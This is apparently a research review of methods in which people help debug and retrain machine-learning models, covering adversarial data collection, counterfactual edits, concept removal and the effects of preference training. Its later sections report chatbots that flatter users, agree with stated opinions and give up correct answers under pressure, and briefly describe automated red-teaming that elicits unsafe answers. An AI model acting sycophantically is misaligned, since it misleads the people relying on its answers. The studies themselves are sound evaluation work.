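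The researchers compared AdaTest with training on CheckList examples, using six topics in each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and recognising duplicate questions. They stopped when new failures became hard to find, after about three or four rounds and 40 to 55 tests per topic. AdaTest usually fixed the model's faults on the topic and on some related topics without causing new ones elsewhere, whereas training on 50 CheckList examples often introduced new faults.

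The most realistic trial involved a Microsoft team whose model picked out to-do items in meeting notes. After three months of work, the model had an F1 score of 0.66 on new data. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real items that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) The team then used AdaTest for four hours and reached 0.77, with a similar gain on a second new dataset. Nobody had planted a fault in the model, and the team had not used the test data to repair it. But the trial involved only one team and did not compare AdaTest with four hours spent on another method.

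A model can still have many failures when its developers struggle to find more. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023), developers had debugged a model with AdaTest until further failures were hard to find, but a new tool quickly revealed about five more categories of failure for each topic, with many examples in each. The same cycle also works for images. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), training on the failures that users found improved performance on those kinds of failure.

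### Removing concepts from a model

Diagnosis is easier when people can see which features the model uses. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then calculates its answer from those scores alone. A person can read the list of concepts and remove any that should not affect the answer.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, ran six sessions in which computer science graduate students debugged models. They used Waterbirds and a set of cat and dog pictures in which the animal correlates with an indoor or outdoor setting. For each dataset, the students debugged one model whose concepts were small image patches and one whose concepts were words. The figures below are worst-group accuracies.

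| Treatment | Birds, patches | Birds, words | Pets, patches | Pets, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then full repair | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Crossing out bad concepts slightly improved the patch models but badly damaged the word models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the word models suffered because they had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches in the patch models, and had come to depend on the shortcuts. After ordinary retraining, the fault returned through related concepts. In one bird model, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake" among the most important concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds.

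The full repair uses the rejected concepts to give each training picture a new weight. The software copies the data and shuffles the labels in the copy, which breaks any link between label and background. It then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled cases from real ones. If the classifier assigns a case probability η of being shuffled, the case's weight is η/(1 − η). Combinations of label and background that are rarer in the real data than they would be by chance get a high weight.

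We can calculate the ideal weights for Waterbirds from the picture counts. If background and bird were unrelated, about 825 of the 4,795 training pictures would show a waterbird on land. There are only 56, so each gets a weight of 825/56, or about 14.7. About 288 would show a waterbird on water, but there are 1,057, so each gets a weight of 288/1,057, or about 0.27. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 54 on water. Such extreme weights can make training unstable, so the method also creates new pictures by mixing the rejected concepts into common types of picture. For example, it blends bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

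The results varied a lot between sessions. For the word model on birds, the standard deviation after the full repair was 16.2 points. Pairs of students who examined the same model agreed on 97.9% of the bird patches but only 51.4% of the bird words.

The students also had considerable help. Their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and told them to mark concepts that were not about the animal. The researchers had added some likely shortcuts to the word lists. The task was then simple, such as judging whether "beach" is part of a bird, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, did about as well as the students. The word models reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on pets after its feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the repair can work when the diagnosis is easy, but little evidence about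 hard diagnoses.

### Judging altered pictures

Bender and colleagues ask less of the human teacher, who doesn't have to work out what the fault is. Their software alters a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies a dark-haired person as "not blond", but switches to "blond" when the software adds make-up and leaves the hair dark. The teacher compares the two pictures and only has to judge whether the hair has become blond. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with the label "not blond", and the classifier learns that make-up is irrelevant.

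The researchers compared four teachers on pictures of a square against a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the square's brightness, but the background's brightness was correlated with the square's.

- A human teacher compared the pictures on a screen.
- An "oracle" teacher was a second model, trained on data without the correlation.
- A "mask" teacher was a program that knew where the square was and checked whether the alteration fell there.
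- A random teacher accepted or rejected each altered picture by the equivalent of a coin toss.

The human, oracle and mask teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced it to guessing.

The random teacher is an important control because the classifier gets extra pictures and extra training as well as feedback, and the pictures or the training might improve it whatever the teacher said. If random answers had worked as well as a person's, the person would have contributed nothing. Clarify had no such control for its phrases.

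Comparing the human with a random teacher, however, exaggerates how much the human helped, because random answers add wrong labels as well as removing useful information. The classifier's accuracy before retraining is a better baseline. Another useful comparison is retraining with extra pictures but no feedback. When the researchers used an image generator to vary the training pictures, average accuracy across the groups rose from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on a test of recognising smiles, but did not change on three other datasets. With the oracle's feedback, average accuracy rose to 94.5% on the squares and 79.6% on the smiles, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles.

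Most of these results come from the oracle, and the comparison with a human covers only the squares. Anyone with enough clean data to train an oracle could use it as the classifier, so its results show how well the method works with nearly perfect feedback. A biologist judging follicles would make some mistakes, and they might not be random. For example, a biologist who believed that large follicles are growing ones would accept alterations that changed only the size. The method chooses its final model by the share of altered pictures the teacher accepts, so this biologist would also approve a model with the same misconception.

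### Whether people notice an unknown fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what is wrong with a model. They trained image classifiers on data in which the images of one class had a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding that feature to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

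The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw one of three types of explanation and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

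| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but people who saw influential training pictures were just as doubtful about the sound model. Even with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and somebody has to think of a concept and ask the software to test it before it can have a score.

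Heat maps also produced false positives. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map for a model that relies entirely on the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the dog pictures, maps from faulty models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the type of heat map. Maps from sound models given the same tagged pictures scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A heat map that highlighted the tag was therefore not reliable evidence that the model used it.

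*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It uses a new way of scoring explanations to argue that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But software may be able to measure a difference between the explanations of faulty and sound models that a person would not see.

In the earlier experiments, the fault was artificial and participants only had to become suspicious. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied natural errors and asked people to describe them. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. For each object, two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, sorted the pictures into groups of similar images with many errors. A third set of groups contained randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine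 learning each looked at 20 pictures from each of 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

The researchers then tested the descriptions on up to 40 further matching pictures each. They counted "broccoli on pizza", for example, as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its accuracy on broccoli in general. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

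How well a description fitted the pictures did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two programs. A good fit can mislead because the programs look for errors. Suppose a model detects 140 of 200 trains in snow and the same share, 70%, of trains elsewhere. A program that collects errors could show a user 20 pictures of trains in snow, including 15 trains that the model missed. "Trains in snow" would describe all 20 pictures, even though snow would not make the model miss more trains.

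Three students described each group. At least one description differed from the others for 75% of the groups from the two programs, and all three differed for 30%. Such disagreement can help in debugging because a team can test every suggestion and keep the ones the tests support, though it is a problem in labeling, where each picture needs one answer. If each student had a 61% chance of being right and guessed independently, at least one of the three would be right 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because all three saw the same misleading pictures.

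The students could not test their ideas, and several wanted to see more than the 20 pictures they had. Johnson and colleagues suggest that debugging tools should let people search for examples that contradict their description of a fault. A user who thought the model missed trains in snow would quickly find many that it detected.

### Whether the order of errors distorts feedback

People who correct explanations usually see them one after another, so early impressions might affect later judgements. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed first relied on it too much afterwards, but the participants in that study could not correct the system. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues repeated the test in a setting closer to real debugging in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025).

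In one study, 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone judged the same 40 pictures, and 60% of the boxes were correct. Depending on the participant, the wrong boxes came mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread. The second experiment had two sessions of 40 pictures, with a fake model update between them.

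The order in which people saw the model's errors made little difference. In the first experiment, the boxes people left on the screen covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups. People who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult pictures. Their own boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. The second experiment found no effect of order on agreement with the model. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were also nearly the same in every group.

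The difference between originally correct and originally wrong boxes was larger. People's final boxes covered 80% of the face when the original box was right and 69% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, the figures were 84% and 69%. Feedback was therefore less accurate on the wrong explanations, which are the ones a repair depends on. The classifier was fictitious, so it is unknown how much these errors would have harmed a retrained model. Participants also knew that the right answer was always a face, so they had to find it in a blurred picture but did not have to work out what a good explanation would look like.

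### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in how much people knew at the start and in whether they could check their ideas.

| Study | What people knew about the fault | Could they test a diagnosis? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enouen and Galhotra | That it lay outside the animal | No | Worst-group gains of 5 to 26 points |
| Lee and colleagues, non-experts | Nothing specific | Yes, with a score | Large gains on faces, small on birds |
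| Ribeiro and Lundberg, to-do items | Nothing planted; the team knew the task well | Yes, in every round | F1 from 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, warned | Which signals to suspect | No | Rejection with concept scores only |
| Adebayo and colleagues, not warned | Nothing | No | No clear rejection |
| Johnson and colleagues | Nothing | No | 51% of descriptions correct |

Knowing about the fault beforehand helps, but only Adebayo and colleagues varied that knowledge while keeping the rest of the task the same. The other rows also differ in models, tasks and participants. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, people with heat maps rated the faulty model the same whether or not they had been warned, so they needed both a suspicion and a tool that could test it.

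Being able to test an idea may matter more than having a specific warning. The to-do team and the users of Clarify started without such a warning, but both could try an idea, see the result and try again. Johnson's students had to settle on descriptions after looking at 20 pictures, and about half of their descriptions were wrong. No experiment here gave the same people the same model with and without a way to test their ideas, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

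A fault must also be one that people can name and software can recognise. Lee and colleagues say that Clarify cannot handle failures that are hard to describe in a short phrase or that need specialist knowledge, and that CLIP covers medical and scientific images poorly. A biologist could type "large follicle" and the software might still fail to divide the images usefully. Bender and colleagues use altered images, so people don't have to name the fault, but their method needs a good image generator. With three older methods of altering images, accuracy on tissue slides stayed the same or fell.

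Researchers already understood the main fault in the face and bird datasets, and the tests that showed large gains measured that same fault. On ImageNet, where the faults were natural and experts looked for them, the gain on the difficult groups was 7.6 points. Developers with an unfamiliar model should probably expect a gain closer to the ImageNet result, at least from a single round of repair.

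## Experiments that retrain models on data people supply

People can help repair a model without working out what is wrong with it. They can write examples that it gets wrong, or edit a text just enough to change the right answer, and developers then retrain the model on the results. They can also add notes about causes that the data leave out. Most of the controlled experiments on these methods date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are very small by current standards. A fair test compares the new data with the same amount of ordinary data, because models often improve with more examples of any kind.

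Many of these experiments use natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. Models often learn shortcuts. In the standard training data, for example, statements containing "not" are usually false, so a model can do fairly well without reading the passage.

### Writing examples until the model fails

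In adversarial data collection, people try to make a model fail, and their examples join its training data. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds of it on natural language inference:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a statement that fits the label but might fool the model.
2. The model answers at once. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
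3. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model, and a third person settles disagreements.
4. The researchers retrain the model on the new statements, including those it got right, and start again with new passages.

The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. This fall overstates the benefit of the new data, because the researchers also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round.

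The test set for each round contains only verified failures. BERT's scores show how far the benefit of each round spread.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures | Older standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
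| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

The score of zero is by design, because the first test set contains only statements that fooled this model. Guessing would score 33%. Data from rounds 1 and 3 helped mainly with failures from the same round, while data from round 2 helped about as much with round 1 failures as with round 2 failures. After two rounds, BERT still did no better than guessing on round 3 failures. Its accuracy on the older test hardly changed.

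The data also improved the skills that writers had targeted. In samples of 500 failures per round, 38% from the first round and 32% from the second involved numbers. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its accuracy changed by less than one point on tests of two well-known shortcuts, negation and words shared with the passage. A small part of the gain may also come from writers' personal habits, because RoBERTa scored four points lower on failures written by people whose work never appeared in its training data.

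Nie and colleagues compared their data with older datasets written by different people about different passages. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by randomly assigning 741 writers to two groups. Both groups wrote questions about the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group received a bonus for each question that fooled a model, and the other wrote ordinary questions with no model present.

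The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The first test set contains questions that people in an earlier project wrote to fool a RoBERTa model. The other three are ordinary question collections from outside the study.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
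|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 21.3 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 21.9 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the adversarial test but worsened them on the others. BERT showed a similar pattern, with ordinary questions giving significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. Training only on the questions that fooled the model worsened results further. Writers had learned which kinds of question BERT answered well and avoided them. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A collection of failures therefore has a distribution shift of its own, since it contains too few of the questions that the model already answers well.

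Developers would normally add failures to the existing training data instead of replacing it. When 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT were added to the original 23,100, BERT, the weaker model, scored higher on 10 of the 12 outside datasets, but RoBERTa scored lower on 10. Adding the same number of ordinary questions instead raised BERT's score on all 12 and RoBERTa's on 8. Ordinary questions were usually the better choice for both models.

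One round of data collection may be too few for a fair trial. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds, which they made feasible by using only ten passages. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements on the same passages without trying to fool any model.

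For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary statements produced the best model. By round 20, the model trained on statements aimed at the changing model was more accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which puts that model's accuracy at about 79%. The model trained on statements aimed at the fixed model scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

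The likely reason is that writers facing a retrained model produce more varied statements. Their earlier approaches have stopped working, so they have to find new ones, whereas writers without a model tend to repeat themselves and their later statements add little. Early on, however, a small set of varied and difficult statements may be hard to learn from. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a team with a small budget could reasonably choose ordinary data.

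After 20 rounds, the models from all three groups did about as well on two outside test sets as the model had done before it was trained on any of the new data. More rounds made adversarial data better than ordinary data for the ten passages that people had written about, but Wallace and colleagues found no sign that the advantage carried over to other passages.

### Changing the answer with a small edit

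A writer trying to fool a model can produce any sentence, so it may be hard to see what separates the inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right. In counterfactual editing, a person takes an existing text and changes only what is needed to reverse its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to do this with film reviews. One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave three stars out of ten. The editor made the review positive by changing only "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to eight stars.

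Such pairs can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. A model can learn to treat the word as evidence of a negative review. If editors reverse the sentiment of every review but leave "horror" in place, the originals and edited versions together contain 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with that word, so it no longer predicts sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple models relied on words such as "horror" and "romantic", and that these words stopped being predictive once training included the edited reviews.

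The researchers trained BERT on about 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. Including the edited reviews raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. On film reviews like the original ones, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%. The gains are good evidence of robustness because both training sets were the same size and the editors had never seen the other kinds of text.

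The method did less well on natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa trained on 8,300 sentence pairs from the same project, most of them edited, with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained on the edited set was no better on text from other sources and was worse on a test involving negation. Edited texts repeat most of the original wording, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Long film reviews may have less of this problem because they offer many places to make a change. When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter.

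Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how careful edits can do harm. One of their passages describes a woman with two children who are eating a pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, just as "horror" appeared in both kinds of review. The model can learn to check the verb and ignore the number. If someone later changes "two" to "three", the model may fail to detect that the statement is now false.

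An edit therefore weakens every feature the editor leaves unchanged, whether a shortcut or a valid clue. Joshi and He prove in a simplified linear model that editing can be worse than not editing if the edited features carry too little of the valid information.

They tested this by sorting real edits into types and training RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. The model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits that added or removed a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Including more types of edit in a set of the same size improved accuracy on text from other sources. But collecting more edits from the same kind of workers brought little benefit, and ordinary data gave better results once the sets held more than about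 2,000 examples.

Editing can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make a true statement false, so statements with a negation word were false even more often in the edited data than in the ordinary data. When Joshi and He tested models on statements that contained a negation word but were not false, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. Yet the edits weakened another shortcut in the same dataset, judging a statement without reading its passage. In experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, a small model that saw only the statements scored 60.2% after training on ordinary data and 44.0% after training on edited data. A team that tested only for this second shortcut would have concluded that the edits worked.

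### Notes on causes that the data leave out

Editing the text can't fix a failure whose cause is missing from the data. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. Smokers are less often obese but have more heart disease, so the model could do badly in a clinic full of former smokers. If the records don't include smoking, nobody can rebalance them for it directly.

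Their solution is to show people each training example with its correct label and ask what else might explain it. For a set of handwritten digits, some of which the researchers had turned upside down or partly erased, the question was "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" Software converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. The model then trains on

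minimise over θ: max over Q of E_Q[ E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | x, c] ]

Here x is the image, y is the correct digit, c is the hidden factor and ℓ is the model's loss with settings θ. Q can be any group that makes up at least a chosen share α of the training data. Training adjusts θ to minimize the loss on the worst such group. This resembles the method Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, except that nobody has to define the groups in advance.

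The inner average is over all labels that go with a given image and hidden factor, so a group counts as bad only if the model does badly on that kind of case in general. Without this average, a group could be any set of examples. The worst group would then just be the model's errors, and no realistic model could do well on it. The written answers stand in for c, and the software treats images with similar pixels and similar answers as one kind of case. The finished model needs only the image, so nobody has to write notes when it is in use.

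In the digit experiment, 10% of the 4,000 training images and all of the test images were upside down. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with people's notes, and 52% when the researchers supplied the true transformations. Shuffling the notes between images lowered accuracy to 42%, which shows that the gain came from what people had written rather than from the new training method.

The other test used records of police stops in New York. The model had to predict from officers' stated reasons whether a stop led to an arrest. In training, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. The annotators did not know that location was the hidden factor, but their notes on matters such as drug dealing and racism contained some information about it. The notes raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, and shuffled notes again gave no gain.

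Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% on the digits and 1.5–5% on the police stops. People's notes produced the smallest gains, 5 and 1.5 points, and supplying the true hidden factor produced the larger ones. The notes helped, but all these models still made many errors.

Annotators also provide useful information without writing anything. To label ImageNet, people clicked on the pictures that showed a given object. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated this process and recorded where people clicked. About 83% of the clicks fell on the object, and training a model to predict the click position as well as the label reduced its reliance on backgrounds. Projects that already pay for labels could collect click positions at no extra annotation cost.

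### What has changed with current language models

The older experiments give some reason to expect smaller gains from stronger models. In Joshi and He's comparison on outside text, edited data changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the original training data helped BERT and hurt RoBERTa. A stronger model may already have learned much of what the new examples teach, so their side effects would matter more. These are only two comparisons between two old models, so they are weak evidence about how a modern chatbot would behave.

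Software can now do much of the searching for failures. AdaTest still relied on a person to choose among machine-written tests. Rainbow Teaming automates more of the search by generating varied prompts that lead a chatbot to give unsafe answers. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), retraining Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chatbot from 2023, on such prompts made it more robust to them without reducing its general abilities. It also became safer against kinds of attack that were not in the training data. These results show that useful failures don't have to come from people. They are also more encouraging than the older results on outside test sets, although refusing unsafe requests is a narrower skill than understanding new text.

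Developers can now also tell a chatbot how to behave, which is easier than retraining it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when someone argues against it. The study collected 9,497 such cases for retraining and also tested an instruction to keep correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments. The instruction improved GPT-4o-mini's resistance by as much as 56.3 percentage points on a set of medical questions. The paper judged instructions alone insufficient, but anyone who advocates retraining on human-found failures should show that it works better than a one-sentence instruction.

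*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that further training on human-written data made chatbots more willing to answer harmful requests. In one condition, the harmfulness score rose by 1.93 points for a small Llama model and 0.90 for a medium one, compared with average rises of 0.06 and 0.01 after training on machine-written text. A possible explanation is that human text differs more from what the models normally write, so learning from it disturbs more of their earlier safety training. The human text was ordinary training material, so the result does not show that training on failures found by people is harmful. Developers should still repeat their safety tests after retraining on human-written data, including tests unrelated to the fault they were fixing.

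Fewer studies directly compare people and machines as sources of repair data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used software to rewrite film reviews more freely than human editors had, and in some settings the resulting data improved a sentiment model more than the human edits did. The more recent studies of automated search and persuasion do not test people and software on the same current model with the same budget, so they do not show which finds more failures or which failures are more useful for retraining. Software is probably cheaper per example, but people may still be needed to decide whether an answer is wrong. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, the model's answer differed from the writer's on 17.5% of statements, but other people confirmed the model's error on only 8.6% of all statements.

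## Experiments that train models on human preferences

A chatbot's base model first learns to predict text from a huge general collection (pretraining), and supervised training then teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training comes after that and uses people's comparisons of answers. Developers can use a reward model, as in RLHF, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

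To measure the effect of preference training, researchers have to compare the finished model with the version saved just before that training began. A comparison with the base model would also include the effect of the earlier training on example answers, which is often larger than the effect of the preferences.

### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for preference training. The researchers used LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In one task, they trained it to summarise Reddit posts using about 120,000 examples, then trained it further through RLHF, with a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested the model from before and after RLHF on new Reddit posts and on news articles. In a second task, the models followed written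 instructions, and the tests on unfamiliar material included instructions whose steps built on one another. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer and picked the better one.

GPT-4, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the RLHF models' answers more often than the supervised models' on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The RLHF models generalised better, especially where the inputs differed most from the training data. The drop in score from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, a more direct measure of generalisation, gave less consistent results. People would probably also prefer the RLHF answers, but the summaries were not necessarily more accurate.

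RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other. After RLHF, answers to the same input were much more alike, and answers to different inputs were somewhat more alike on some measures. Theory predicts this narrowing, because reward-based training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. A user who doubts an answer and asks again is then more likely to get the same one. But preferences may not be the only cause. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-word predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

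Later work suggests that better supervised training could close some of the gap in generalisation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training prompts varied in wording and the examples included worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that supervised training generalises when its data contain enough examples of each solution method. Reinforcement learning can find a balanced mix of methods by exploring. Neither result concerns human preferences, but both suggest that the advantage Kirk and colleagues found may not come entirely from the preferences.

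### Gains and losses in trustworthiness

An overall preference score can hide gains in some areas and losses in others. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) therefore tested five aspects of trustworthiness separately. The researchers used about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness to train four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the answers that annotators had chosen, then trained one copy of each with a reward model and another with DPO.

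| Aspect | Measure | Change from the base model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model did not recognise as wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (reward model) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements that the model agreed with | From under 40% to over 80% | Supervised |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down by 25% on average | Supervised |
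| Privacy | Leaks of details that the user had asked it to protect | Up by 12% on average | Preference |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a text | Little net change | The stages had opposite effects |

The changes in moral judgement and stereotypes may both come from a greater tendency to say yes. Every action in the moral test was wrong, so the right answer was always "yes, this is against human morality", while "yes" was always the wrong answer in the stereotype test. A model that had become more inclined to say yes would improve on the first test and get worse on the second without learning anything about morality or groups of people. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in stereotypes comes from a greater tendency to agree with the user. A moral test that mixed right and wrong actions would help to show whether the model's moral judgement had improved.

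The same human choices can affect a model's toxicity differently depending on how the model is trained on them. Annotators usually chose the less toxic answer, but 5.7% of the chosen answers were still highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A model that imitates the chosen answers also learns from the toxic ones, while a model that learns from the comparisons also learns that the less toxic answer is usually preferred. In these experiments, toxicity rose slightly in the supervised stage and fell again in the preference stage, although the changes were small enough to be noise.

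Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but did not test any. The losses in truthfulness and the rise in stereotypes mostly did not come from training on comparisons. They still come from training on human feedback, because the supervised stage also used answers that annotators had preferred.

### Whether preference training creates sycophancy

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. They can now check this using models whose developers publish a copy after every training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) ran three tests on three such models. In the first, the model answered maths and medical questions, then faced increasingly elaborate rebuttals of its correct answers. In the second, the model was given a description of a user's opinions and asked to take a side, so agreeing with the user 50% of the time would be neutral.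 The third measured how often the model validated users, avoided giving direct guidance or accepted doubtful assumptions when asked for personal advice.

Each cell gives the rate of sycophancy in the base model, after supervised training and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 65.9% → 53.4% → 48.0% | 78.4% → 60.5% → 63.8% | 59.0% → 50.9% → 45.1% |
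| Agreeing with an opinion | 71.4% → 91.8% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% → 81.8% | 72.1% → 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flattering the user in advice | 41.2% → 76.6% → 74.2% | 52.9% → 83.9% → 87.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% → 73.7% |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. Most of the rise in agreement and flattery happened before this stage. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came after preference training, when the model was rewarded for answers a program can check.

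Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each of three models and measured how strongly the training examples produced it. In the preference data, chosen answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three models, so this data favoured sycophancy. But the supervised data were about as sycophantic on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples.

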